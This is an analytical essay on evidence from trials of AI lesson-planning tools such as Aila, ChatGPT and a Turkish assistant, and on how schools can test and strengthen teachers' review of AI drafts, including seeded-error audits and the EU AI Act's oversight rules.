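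Teachers saved this time without using Aila much. Although 81% tried it at least once, they used it for only about 7% of lessons in an average week, and less as the term went on. According to the Education Endowment Foundation, many teachers seldom needed to plan a whole lesson from scratch and preferred other AI tools.

Hills and Henkel (2026) write in *Can AI give teachers their Sunday nights back?* that the entire saving came from those 7% of lessons. If so, those lessons must have been unusually slow to prepare. Even if Aila cut their preparation time to zero, they would otherwise have had to take about 3.5 times as long as the average lesson to produce a 24.6% saving overall (24.6% divided by 7%). If Aila halved the time, they would have had to take seven times as long as the average. This could be true of lessons on unfamiliar topics if most other lessons only need small changes to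 last year's slides.

The time saving reported for ChatGPT is also large relative to how much teachers used it. If the lessons planned with ChatGPT would otherwise have taken a typical amount of time to prepare, ChatGPT must have cut that time by 93% to produce the reported saving, usually by helping with just one activity per lesson.

Other features of the trials may have added to the time savings. Teachers knew which group they were in, and the Aila trial measured time from their own weekly diaries. In the ChatGPT trial, the researchers asked the comparison group not to use AI, so teachers who already relied on it had to stop. In the Aila trial, the comparison group could use any other AI tool, but the researchers asked both groups not to look for new resources on Oak's website. Aila draws on Oak's lessons, so only the comparison group lost access to them completely. Teachers in that group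 who used to download Oak's materials would have had to spend time replacing them.

The comparison group could use other AI, which makes Aila's advantage harder to detect. For the same reason, the savings of 31% and 24% don't establish which tool saves more time.

Teachers who used Aila more often saved more time, even when the evaluators left out the first week and the half-term break. But teachers chose how much to use it, and the heaviest users may have had more lessons to plan from scratch. The EEF gave the overall time saving a "high" security rating, its term for how much confidence a result deserves. Random assignment makes it likely that Aila saved time, but it is less certain how much it would save teachers who can still use Oak's website.

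### What the quality ratings cover

EEF's *New trial will find out if Oak’s AI-powered lesson planning tool can...* describes a sound plan for judging quality, in which an independent panel would rate the lessons without knowing whether the teacher had used Aila. The evaluation found that resources from the Aila group were no worse than the others.

This result depends heavily on how many of the resources teachers had made with Aila. Suppose the panel rated a typical selection, in which 7% of the resources were made with Aila. If those resources were one point worse on a five-point scale, the group's average would fall by only 0.07 points. With ratings that typically vary by about a point, the panel would need to rate roughly 3,200 resources from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop. The comparison is much more informative if most of the group's resources came from lessons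 planned with Aila.

The ChatGPT trial had less of this problem because teachers used the tool for more of their lessons. A panel of teachers noticed no difference in quality there either, but the researchers advised caution because the sample of resources was limited.

According to the EEF, many teachers in the Aila trial in England adapted its output before using it in class, and the need to do so was one reason they didn't use it more consistently. This is better evidence of active review than the 1.5% edit rate among teachers using Shiksha Copilot, but the two aren't directly comparable because teachers in the Aila trial could also report changes that Shiksha Copilot's logs would have missed. The finding also doesn't include a rate or specify whether teachers changed the objectives or only the slides.

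The trial also doesn't show whether the adaptations helped. Where teachers had adapted a plan, the panel would have judged the combined work of Aila and the teacher. To measure the teacher's contribution, the panel would have to rate Aila's draft and the teacher's version without knowing which was which. If the draft scored just as well, the teacher might have spent time on changes that made no difference, or on fitting the lesson to a class the panel had never met.

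### Lower motivation in Turkey

In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth measured how students responded when their teachers were given an AI assistant. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, the experiment included 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools. Some teachers taught as usual, some received the assistant, and others received the assistant with weekly reminders of how much they had used it. Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, adds that the schools belonged to a private chain and that the researchers had adapted the assistant to Turkey's national curriculum. Teachers had the assistant for ten weeks.

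The table gives the effects in standard deviations. The last column converts each effect into the percentile where a student who started at the 50th would end up, assuming a normal distribution.

| Outcome | Students | Effect | New percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | All | −0.11 | 46th |
| Exam results | All | No significant change | |
| Exam results | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.129 | 45th |
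| Confidence | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.183 | 43rd |

Students whose teachers had the assistant showed less intrinsic motivation, which is the desire to learn something for its own sake. They found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. The decline was modest, but it occurred over just ten weeks, and the assistant was only one influence on the lessons.

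The exam results are harder to interpret. An outside body ran the exams, so differences in how strictly teachers mark can't explain the results. But Pedro (2026), in *AI Can Make Teachers More Productive. But What About The Students?*, notes that scores were remarkably high in both groups. An exam can't register much change among students who would get nearly full marks either way, so the unchanged average could hide some harm or some benefit. This ceiling may also partly explain why the losses appeared under lower-performing teachers, whose students' scores had more room to rise or fall. It can't explain the fall in those students' confidence, which the exam didn't measure.

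Motivation fell more among students whose teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. This is slightly puzzling, because teachers in the comparison group could use other AI tools, and the heavy users among them probably did. The assistant should therefore have made less difference to how much AI heavy users used. Perhaps they adopted the assistant with particular enthusiasm, or it was worse than the tools it replaced. The second possibility would also fit the finding that teachers who had used AI more before the trial became more pessimistic about its effect on learning, while lighter users became more optimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest instead that initial awe at AI gives way to awareness of its drawbacks.

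Edutopia's *Using AI for Lesson Planning* reports that students lost more interest the more control their teachers gave up to the tool. Using a tool heavily doesn't necessarily mean giving up control, since a teacher could ask for a draft every day and rewrite each one.

### Whether missing review caused the harm

Sungu suspects that stronger teachers treat the AI's output as a first draft and adapt it to their classes, while weaker teachers are more likely to use it as it is. If this explanation is right, teachers' review of the output is central to its effects.

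The logs give Sungu's idea some support. The researchers conclude from the median of two prompts per conversation that "teachers typically accepted AI-generated outputs with minimal iteration". But that figure covers all the teachers, not just the lower-performing ones, and leaves out any revision outside the tool. The researchers didn't observe lessons or analyse the materials teachers used, so they can't tell whether lower-performing teachers revised less, or whether students lost most where their teachers revised least.

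Weaker teachers may have revised as much as stronger ones, but less well. A teacher with poor subject knowledge can spend an hour on a worksheet and still leave a wrong answer in the answer key. In that case, telling her to review more carefully would achieve little.

The losses may also have had more to do with the students than with the teachers. The researchers classified teachers as lower-performing if their students had lower marks before the experiment, but some good teachers have low-achieving classes. If the assistant pitched its materials at an average class, they would have been too hard for these students, though careful review could have fixed this.

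The effects also depend on what the AI-generated materials replaced. A teacher who had relied on a good textbook or a colleague's worksheets might have switched to something worse, even if she checked every page. Learning a new tool takes time that she could have spent on her students. With 193 teachers split into smaller groups, some of the difference between stronger and weaker teachers could be due to chance.

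Two other plausible explanations could apply even if the materials had no flaws or teachers had caught every error. One is that teachers lost what Sungu calls their personal voice, meaning their own examples, humour and style. "If everything is very uniform, it just becomes a bit more boring," he told Barshay. The other is that teachers with a finished plan thought less about the lesson. Pedro finds the second more convincing, because teachers develop partly by working out the structure of a lesson and anticipating misconceptions.

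Sungu thinks the trial may understate the risks, since some teachers in the comparison group were probably using AI too. That's right if the harm came from AI-generated material in general. If it came from something specific to this assistant, such as dull exercises, the trial is much weaker evidence about teachers who use a different tool.

An experiment could isolate the effect of teacher review by giving all teachers the same AI-generated lessons. Half would teach them unchanged, and half would first adapt them for their classes. By comparing the original and adapted lessons and testing the students, researchers could see what teachers had changed and whether it helped. They would need to screen the lessons for serious errors beforehand, because the teachers using unchanged lessons could not correct them.

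### A more positive result from Bogotá

AI planning seems to have raised achievement in a trial in state schools in low-income areas of Bogotá (Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales, 2026, *Complementing Teachers*). Maths teachers could use ShaIA, a platform that helps them plan for students at different levels in the same class, and were trained to use it. After about three months, maths scores were around 0.2 standard deviations higher than in comparison schools, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

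This result is preliminary and quite fragile. The trial had 158 eligible schools, but the three-month results come from only 29, which the researchers did not select at random. Some schools assigned to use ShaIA had declined, and a few comparison schools had received it in their place. The estimate doubled to about 0.4 when the researchers compared schools only within the small groups originally used for randomisation, but very few schools contributed to that estimate.

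The 29 schools may be unrepresentative in ways nobody measured, such as how keen the head of maths is. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales call this worry "unfounded", which seems too confident given that their evidence is the schools' resemblance to the rest on many measured characteristics. Most of the gains were in probability and statistics and in problem-solving. The researchers planned final tests for the end of the 2026 school year, which should give a much firmer answer.

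If the gain is confirmed, differences in how teachers used the tools may explain why the results differed from Turkey's. ShaIA was built around adapting lessons to different students, while only a small share of conversations with the Turkish assistant concerned topics such as misconceptions or differentiation. The training may have mattered as much as the software, but the trial can't separate their effects. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales expected the platform to be especially useful to less effective teachers, the opposite of the pattern in Turkey.

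### Why the English and Turkish results can both be right

Aila could have saved teachers time without making their resources worse, while the Turkish assistant made lessons less interesting. The English trials didn't measure interest. Even if the Aila trial had measured it, only about two in every 30 lessons would have used Aila, so a small loss of interest in those lessons would barely have changed pupils' view of a subject.

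The pupils' ages may also matter, though nobody has tested this. In English primary schools, one teacher usually takes a class for most subjects, so she knows her pupils well and has many other hours to show her own style. A Turkish high school student may see the chemistry teacher for only a few lessons a week, so more of what the student knows about that teacher comes from the materials.

A panel that sees only the written resources could also give two sets the same rating even though one leads to better lessons. For example, a plan on cell division might ask students to put pictures of mitosis in order and then explain their choices. A teacher who wrote the plan herself might have included the fourth picture because last year's class confused two of the stages. She would be ready for that mistake and would know not to cut the picture if the lesson ran late. A teacher who downloaded an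 identical plan might skip it.

Kirschner similarly argues that choosing examples and predicting misconceptions are central to teaching, not clerical preparation for it. He is right that a lesson plan isn't a lesson, but this doesn't mean that teachers must write every plan themselves. Teachers have long used textbooks and colleagues' plans, and they can think hard about a lesson someone else wrote. It is unclear whether they still do so when AI produces the plan in seconds and it looks finished.

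Repetition is also hard to see in a single resource. A quiz with a starter, three checks and an exit question may be good, but a class that gets the same format in every subject for a term could tire of it. A panel rating one lesson from each of 200 teachers would not see how often each class gets that format.

The EEF's next trial, described in *Does guided use of Microsoft Copilot reduce the time teachers spend...*, should show more of what happens in the classroom. It is planned for February to May 2027 in English colleges for students aged 16 to 19. Some departments will get short, practical guidance on planning with Microsoft's AI assistant, and others will carry on as usual. The researchers plan to collect diaries and lesson materials and observe some lessons, and they may hold focus groups with students. The listed measures don't include exam results, so the trial may show whether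 lessons feel different but probably won't show whether students learn more.

### The teachers who save the most time

In the Aila trial, the teachers who benefited most were newer teachers, those with less confidence in their subject or teaching knowledge, and those with more confidence in technology. John Roberts, Oak's interim chief executive, told Hills and Henkel that planning from scratch is particularly slow for new teachers. They therefore have the most time to save by starting from a draft.

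New teachers may also have the most trouble checking AI-generated materials. They have seen fewer classes misunderstand the topic and have less sense of how long an activity takes. A new teacher who is also unsure of the biology may not question a worksheet that puts DNA copying at the wrong stage. Similarly, in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists far more than they misled senior ones.

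Time savings can make this problem look like a success. Suppose a new teacher needs 60 minutes to plan a lesson from scratch, and 5 minutes to get a draft from an AI tool. If she spends 25 minutes checking and adapting the draft, she saves 30 minutes. If she uses it unchecked, she saves 55 minutes, and her diary for the trial will record a larger time saving. Sungu, by contrast, says in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds* that improving AI output and adjusting it to his university class takes as much time as he had saved.

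The EEF draws a similar distinction between saving time and planning well. It advises teachers to check that AI-generated materials are accurate, well sequenced and suitable for their pupils. It also asks schools to consider how far a tool encourages "a complete cognitive offload" of planning, where teachers hand over the thinking too, and how this might affect their professional expertise. The trial didn't test whether Aila had this effect. The EEF has set up a £2.5 million fund for research on generative AI and learning, including cognitive offloading.

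Planning gives new teachers practice, so handing it to AI could slow the growth of the judgement they need to check AI drafts. But without AI, a new teacher often writes a plan late at night on a topic she has never taught, or uses a worksheet from an unknown website. Either could be worse than an AI draft, even if she misses some of the draft's flaws. New teachers who lack confidence don't necessarily lack ability, and an anxious one may check more carefully than a confident one.

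The Aila evaluators could help settle part of this by comparing the quality ratings of lessons planned with Aila and similar lessons planned without it, separately for new and experienced teachers. If new teachers' resources were at least as good with Aila, their time saving would look much more like a real benefit. If ratings fell as the time saving rose, teachers were probably saving some of that time by reviewing less.

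## Ways to keep review effective

Most teachers already say they check AI drafts, so reminding them to be careful probably won't change much. More promising remedies change when a teacher sees the draft, how much she sees at once, or what she must do before approving it. Researchers have tested hardly any of these on lesson planning, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

### Writing objectives before seeing the model's

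A teacher who lists her own objectives before opening the tool can compare the AI-generated draft with them. This is one of the few remedies that help with omission errors. Rough notes are enough. For the cell division unit, she might write "microscope, compare two stages, meiosis after mitosis". If the draft has no microscope objective, she can find the gap by matching the two lists. Without the notes, she would have to notice the omission on her own.

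The evidence for making notes before seeing the AI's output is indirect and mixed. The raters in Taiwan who scored teaching videos before seeing the AI's scores seldom changed their own towards a score that was deliberately wrong. But participants in the tumour cell study moved about halfway towards the AI's estimate, even though they had made their own first. A teacher who makes notes has a record of her first view, but she may still abandon it too easily.

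If a teacher pastes her notes into the prompt, the draft will probably suit her class better, but it may also repeat any gaps in them. She could first ask for a list without the notes, compare it with her own, and then give the model both. This takes one more prompt and perhaps ten minutes per unit. A teacher who barely knows the topic gains least because her own list will be short, so she would do better to start from the syllabus.

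### Using AI to criticise a teacher's draft

The teacher can also write the objectives herself and ask the model to find problems. Then, if she is too tired or rushed to review its feedback, she still uses her own objectives rather than unreviewed ones written by the AI.

Models can be good critics of wording. Jacobsen and colleagues gave GPT-4, experts and student teachers the same instructions for commenting on the flawed maths goal, including criteria for a good learning goal. GPT-4's feedback covered about as many of the planted mistakes as the experts' and almost twice as many as the student teachers'. Trainees ignored many of the suggestions, so they corrected only roughly 40% of the mistakes with GPT-4's feedback, 34% with the experts' and 18% with the student teachers'.

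These trainees were revising an assigned goal, and teachers may defend their own objectives more stubbornly. The mistakes were also visible in the wording of the goal. A model that can detect a missing activity verb has no way to detect that the class has never read a research paper unless someone mentions it.

The teacher also has to review the AI's criticism. GPT-4 wrote an average of 234 words about a single sentence. At that rate, its comments on ten objectives would exceed 2,300 words, and some would probably be wrong or trivial. She can avoid this by asking narrow questions, such as which syllabus points have no objective or which quiz questions test none of her objectives, and can check each answer in seconds. ARCHED's analysis component answers a similarly narrow question about Bloom levels. The main drawback of using AI as a critic is that the teacher has to write the first draft,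 so she saves less time than she would by generating it.

### Making acceptance take some thought

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can take advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They asked 199 people online to reduce a meal's carbohydrates by replacing an ingredient. Some people had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation immediately.

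They still followed many of them, and they tended to like the most effective designs least. The benefit was also larger for people who enjoy thinking hard, who may need the help less.

Newer tests suggest that extra steps alone do little. Students in Tao and colleagues' study were no more selective when they made separate decisions, and Beck and colleagues' volunteers missed more errors when they had to correct the figures they rejected. This requirement made accepting a figure easier than rejecting it, which works against the purpose of review.

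Asking teachers for a reason before they accept an objective makes better use of their effort. For example, a teacher might have to name something the class has already done that prepares them for "Critique two research papers" before she can approve it. She can't answer honestly without thinking about the class. A general question such as "Why is this objective suitable?" is much weaker, because she could answer "it fits the syllabus" for every objective. No study appears to have tested either question on teachers who approve objectives.

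A teacher who spends 30 seconds on each reason needs five minutes for ten objectives, but two and a half hours for all 300 sections of a 30-lesson course. Many teachers would soon paste the same answer into every section or have a chatbot write the reasons. Designers should therefore ask for reasons only where a mistake would spread to other materials.

### Smaller batches

Splitting a term's plans into weekly batches gives a teacher more time per plan only if she spends more time in total.

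Spreading the review over several sessions may also help because the teacher is less tired, although there is little evidence on how much tiredness affects the review of lesson plans. She also knows more about the class by the time she reviews the later lessons, and this benefit seems more reliable.

Reviewing materials close to the lesson is hard for teachers who have no time to plan on ordinary school days, which is often why they plan in bulk. A reasonable compromise is to approve the term's objectives and outline in one sitting, when gaps and repetition are easiest to see, and check each week's lessons shortly before teaching them. Schools would then have to stop asking for a full term of finished plans in advance.

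### A second reader

A second reader adds little if she misses the same flaws as the first reader or relies on the first to do the checking. In Skitka's study, pairs of students who shared the same monitoring job did no better than students flying alone.

Giving each reader a different job should help, because each then knows that nobody else is doing it. A colleague who teaches the same course could compare the objectives with the syllabus without seeing the class teacher's comments, while the class teacher concentrates on whether her students are ready.

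A second reader takes up a colleague's time, which trials that record only the planner's hours would not count. If five teachers share a unit, a 20-minute review works out to four minutes per teacher. A second reader is seldom worth the time for one practice task in one lesson.

### Training in a model's typical errors

Training can show teachers where to look for errors if it covers the kinds of task on which a model often fails, rather than just warning that "AI can make mistakes."

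Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures to decide whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern / all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern / correct items that fit the pattern

Suppose a school audits 200 AI-generated objectives and finds 20 with a serious flaw. Thirty of the 200 use the verb "analyse", and of those, 12 are flawed and 18 are not. The pattern's coverage is 12/20, or 60%, and its error ratio is 12/18, or 0.67. A warning about "analyse" would point teachers to most of the flaws without making them suspicious of every objective. Stringham and colleagues treated an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong item in three, as high enough to be worth teaching.

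They then taught 20 people about the strengths and weaknesses of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, on multiple-choice exam questions. Before and after the training, participants said whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions. Eighteen became better at anticipating its failures, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). But participants saw the same questions both times and the study had no untrained group, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

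The training also made participants worse at anticipating failures in four subjects, apparently because they applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. On moral scenarios, their accuracy fell from 64% to 12%, though on questions about general facts it rose from 13% to 87%. A teacher who has learned to distrust "analyse" might likewise waste time on sound objectives that use the verb, or check objectives that use "compare" less carefully.

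People also need to be able to correct the errors they anticipate. An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues used the same descriptions and found that training didn't make people's final answers more accurate when they had the model's help. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may know the model is unreliable on a question and still be unable to answer it.

The weakest step was finding the patterns automatically. Stringham and colleagues tested whether software could describe groups of questions that models were known to fail, using only the errors. On a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match), a simple prompt to a language model often scored close to 4, but the method from the earlier study never scored above 3.25. Descriptions with scores that low often left out something important, so people may have been learning from a poor list.

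For now, a school should probably build its list from errors that its own teachers have found in their own subjects. This takes little effort at first, but someone has to keep the list current. Gemini's mistakes on maths tasks changed within seven weeks, so an outdated warning could lead teachers to check for the wrong things.

### Flagging drafts that probably need changes

Software could also show the teacher which drafts to read first. Borchers and colleagues tested this idea on Tutoria's comments on students' answers. They trained several models to predict from a draft's text whether a teacher would edit it, then tested the models on teachers left out of the training data.

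The best model had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.75, meaning it had a 75% chance of scoring a randomly chosen draft that a teacher edited above one that a teacher left alone. Guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval for the AUC ran from 0.54 to 0.77, so the model's ranking could be moderately useful or barely better than chance. The estimate is unusually close to the top of its interval, so the result probably depends heavily on a few teachers with many drafts.

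Suppose teachers would change 220 of 1,000 drafts (22%, as in Tutoria), and the software flags the 300 drafts with the highest scores. The table assumes that scores for the drafts teachers would change and scores for the drafts they wouldn't both follow normal distributions with the same spread.

| AUC | Drafts needing changes among the 300 flagged | Drafts needing changes among the 700 unflagged |
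|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (guessing) | 66 | 154 |
| 0.54 | 75 | 145 |
| 0.75 | 127 | 93 |
| 0.77 | 132 | 88 |

At 0.75, a teacher who read only the flagged drafts, 300 of 1,000, would see 58% of those that need changes. That helps if she would otherwise have read 300 at random, but it's a poor reason to skip the other 700, because about one in eight of them still needs changes.

Flags can reduce the number of flaws a teacher catches. Suppose all 220 drafts have real flaws, and without flags she catches 60% of them, or 132. With flags, she reads the flagged drafts closely and catches 80% of their flaws, but she skims the rest and catches only 20%, for a total of about 120. She would have to catch about a third of the flaws in the unflagged drafts to do as well as she did without flags.

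The model also predicts whether teachers will edit a draft, which is different from whether the draft contains an error. Edited drafts were longer on average than unedited ones (48 words against 42) and more likely to contain detailed explanations, so a model may learn to flag long-winded comments. A short, confidently worded sentence that is wrong could get a low score. If teachers habitually miss a kind of error, drafts containing it will count as fine in the training data, and the software will steer later teachers away from similar drafts.

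Borchers and colleagues think that information about the student's answer, the teacher and the situation could improve the predictions. For lesson plans, direct checks may be more useful. Software could flag a syllabus point with no matching objective or a quiz answer that contradicts the textbook, and show the teacher why. A tool should also mix some randomly chosen unflagged drafts into the priority list without marking them. This takes a little extra reading time but shows how many flaws the flags miss.

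### Measuring review with seeded errors

A school that wants to know whether any of these remedies works can plant known errors in AI drafts and count how many its reviewers find. It might prepare 20 errors across a department's plans:

- 5 factual errors, such as DNA copying in prophase
- 5 objectives at the wrong Bloom level
- 5 tasks that don't suit the class described in the plan
- 5 gaps, made by deleting an objective that the syllabus requires

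If reviewers find 14 of the 20, the detection rate is 70%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method gives a 95% interval from the observed rate p, the number of errors n and z = 1.96:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

For 14 out of 20, the centre is 0.668 and the margin is 0.187, so the interval is about 48% to 85%. A larger set of errors would narrow the interval.

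| Errors found | Detection rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60–78% |

A school whose score rises from 14 to 17 out of 20 after a training day therefore has little evidence that the training worked. The formula also treats each error as a separate test. If five teachers each look for the same four errors, one obscure error lowers everyone's result, so the interval should be wider.

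The detection rate can also be used to estimate how many real flaws remain. Suppose the reviewers who found 70% of the planted errors also found 21 real ones. If real flaws are about as easy to find as planted ones, the plans contained about 30 (21 divided by 0.7), and about 9 remain. Given the interval for 14 out of 20, between about 4 and 23 could remain. The estimate will be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, which is likely when someone invents them in a hurry.

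A useful test should also record how many sound items reviewers reject. It should keep errors rare, because people become more suspicious when every page has a mistake, as the signal detection model predicts. A test with 20 errors among several hundred items is more realistic than one with 20 among 40.

Secret tests can make teachers feel that the school is trying to catch them out. The school should tell staff that planted errors will appear at some point in the term, explain why, and let them help design the test. Teachers will probably review more carefully after that, so the results will somewhat overstate how well they usually review, but keeping their trust seems worth it.

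Individual scores are also too uncertain to use in appraisals. If a teacher finds two of four planted errors, the 95% interval for their detection rate is about 15% to 85%. The school should report results for the department and by type of error, and use them to fix the process. If reviewers find all the factual errors but none of the gaps, they may only need to have the syllabus beside the plan as they review.

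Above all, no planted error should reach a class. The safest way to prevent this is to put the errors in copies that teachers can't download or print, and keep the real plans elsewhere. The organiser should list every error with its location and correction, and a second person should check off each one when the test ends. The test should end well before anyone teaches the lessons, and reviewers should then see all the errors, including the ones they missed.

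### How much extra review is worth

Each remedy uses up some of the time that AI saves. Teachers in the Aila trial saved 49 minutes a week after whatever checking they did. A teacher planning a three-week unit with AI might spend 10 minutes on her own objectives, 5 on reasons for accepting the AI's, and 5 extra minutes a week checking the coming lessons, while a colleague spends 10 minutes on the syllabus. The total is 40 minutes, or about 13 a week, roughly a quarter of the time saved. Teachers in the ChatGPT trial saved only 25 minutes a week, and the same checks would use up more than half of that.

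Whether a check is worthwhile depends mostly on how much harm it prevents:

time worth spending per item = chance of a flaw × rise in detection rate × time lost if the flaw gets through

Suppose a check raises the detection rate by 20 percentage points. If 5% of quiz questions are flawed and each flaw wastes 30 minutes, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.3 minutes, or 18 seconds, per question. If 20% of objectives are flawed and each flaw wastes three hours of lessons, it saves an average of 0.2 × 0.2 × 180 = 7.2 minutes per objective. These rates are invented, but checking an objective would save more time than checking a question under most plausible ones. The real savings should be higher, because these figures include only the teacher's time and a whole class loses the same lessons.

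### What the EU's AI Act covers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them (which the article calls "automation bias"), override their output and stop them. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills, training and authority.

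Lesson planning is not one of the Act's high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list the four in education: deciding on admissions or assigning students to institutions and programmes, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour in tests.

The second use could confuse people who call objectives "learning outcomes". In the Act, evaluating learning outcomes means judging what a student has learned. A tool that writes or improves objectives doesn't do that. According to the European Commission's draft, even a tool that assesses students falls into this category only if its evaluation contributes to a final result.

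| What the AI does | Status under the draft guidelines |
|---|---|
| Proposes grades for tests that count towards a final mark | High-risk |
| Recommends a beginner, intermediate or advanced class for a student | High-risk |
| Gives feedback on practice work that doesn't count towards a grade | Not high-risk |
| Checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording | Exempt |
| Drafts objectives and lesson plans | Not among the listed uses |

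A planning tool could still become high-risk if it gained new functions. If it also marked the final test and proposed grades, for example, the grading would be high-risk. A tool that writes the final exam is harder to classify. The exam checker is exempt partly because it doesn't change the exam's content or difficulty, whereas an exam writer determines both. But the draft also exempts a tool that prepares questions for an educator to use in assessing whether a student is ready for a course.

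The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data in teaching* (2026) fit this reading. They list lesson planning, including organising learning objectives, among the ways AI can support teachers. They also classify tools for tracking students' progress as high-risk, but under the later draft on classification, tools that track progress to inform teachers generally are not. Schools should follow the draft on this point, because it is more specific, and check the final version when there is one.

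The EU AI Act's high-risk rules for education don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) lists their start date as 2 December 2027. An amendment postponed them from August 2026, partly because technical standards were late.

So Article 14 will not require anyone to protect teachers from automation bias when they plan lessons. Even where it applies, it may do little by itself. The doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output, and wrong advice still affected their diagnoses. Requiring that reviewers be aware of automation bias is much weaker than requiring evidence that they find errors.

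However, the Act could affect how schools measure review, because it also treats AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk. A school that used AI to score individual teachers on how well they catch seeded errors might face stricter rules than it does for the planning tool. Recording only department totals in a spreadsheet would avoid this problem.

### England's product standards

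England's Department for Education published safety standards for generative AI products in schools in January 2026. *Choosing AI for your school* (Urquhart, 2026) describes them from the viewpoint of Oak National Academy, which makes Aila. The standards focus particularly on harmful content, especially where pupils see it directly. They also warn against products that encourage emotional dependence or weaken independent thinking, mainly in pupils.

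Urquhart suggests asking whether a tool for teachers strengthens their expertise or lets them bypass it. Several trainee teachers told Oak that they worried about relying on AI before they had learned to plan. Urquhart also acknowledges that errors might go unnoticed, particularly by new teachers and non-specialists.

These are good questions, but a supplier can answer most of them by describing its product. Urquhart answers that Aila provides a scaffold and keeps the teacher in control, which describes what a teacher can do with the tool. A school that wants to know what its teachers do should also ask what share of deliberately planted errors teachers catch in a test, broken down by their experience and subject knowledge.

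### Whether required oversight can excuse a flawed tool

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. He argues that requiring human oversight can therefore make things worse by legitimising flawed tools. Officials feel safe adopting these tools because a person will check the output, and when something goes wrong, they and the supplier can blame that person.

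For example, a school might buy a planning tool that often pitches lessons too high, while its policy makes teachers responsible for everything they use. A new teacher misses the problem and gets the complaint. Nobody asks the supplier to fix the tool or asks the head teacher why new staff had no time to check. The shift to general-purpose chatbots makes this more likely because, as the European Commission's guidelines for educators point out, the job of judging whether AI suits a teaching purpose is moving from developers to teachers.

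Green wants organisations to justify using an algorithm and to show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. He wants the public to be able to review that case before they adopt it. He doesn't conclude that organisations should drop human review and trust the algorithm.

One reply is that planning differs from the government decisions that worried Green. An official who oversees a risk score may have little information about the person beyond what the algorithm uses, while a teacher knows her class, delivers the lesson and can change it halfway through. She also catches some errors that would get through without review. This is a good reason to keep teachers' review, but it is less convincing for a non-specialist who approves a term of plans in an afternoon, because she has few of these advantages.

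EU regulators have accepted part of Green's point. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's guidelines don't let suppliers escape the high-risk category just by requiring human involvement. The same principle would help with planning tools, even though the high-risk rules don't cover them. A school could ask the supplier how often unedited drafts are wrong, test whether its own staff find planted errors, and give them time to check drafts properly. If staff find only 4 of 20 planted errors, the school needs a better tool or a better process, and shouldn't treat a teacher's approval as proof that a plan is sound.
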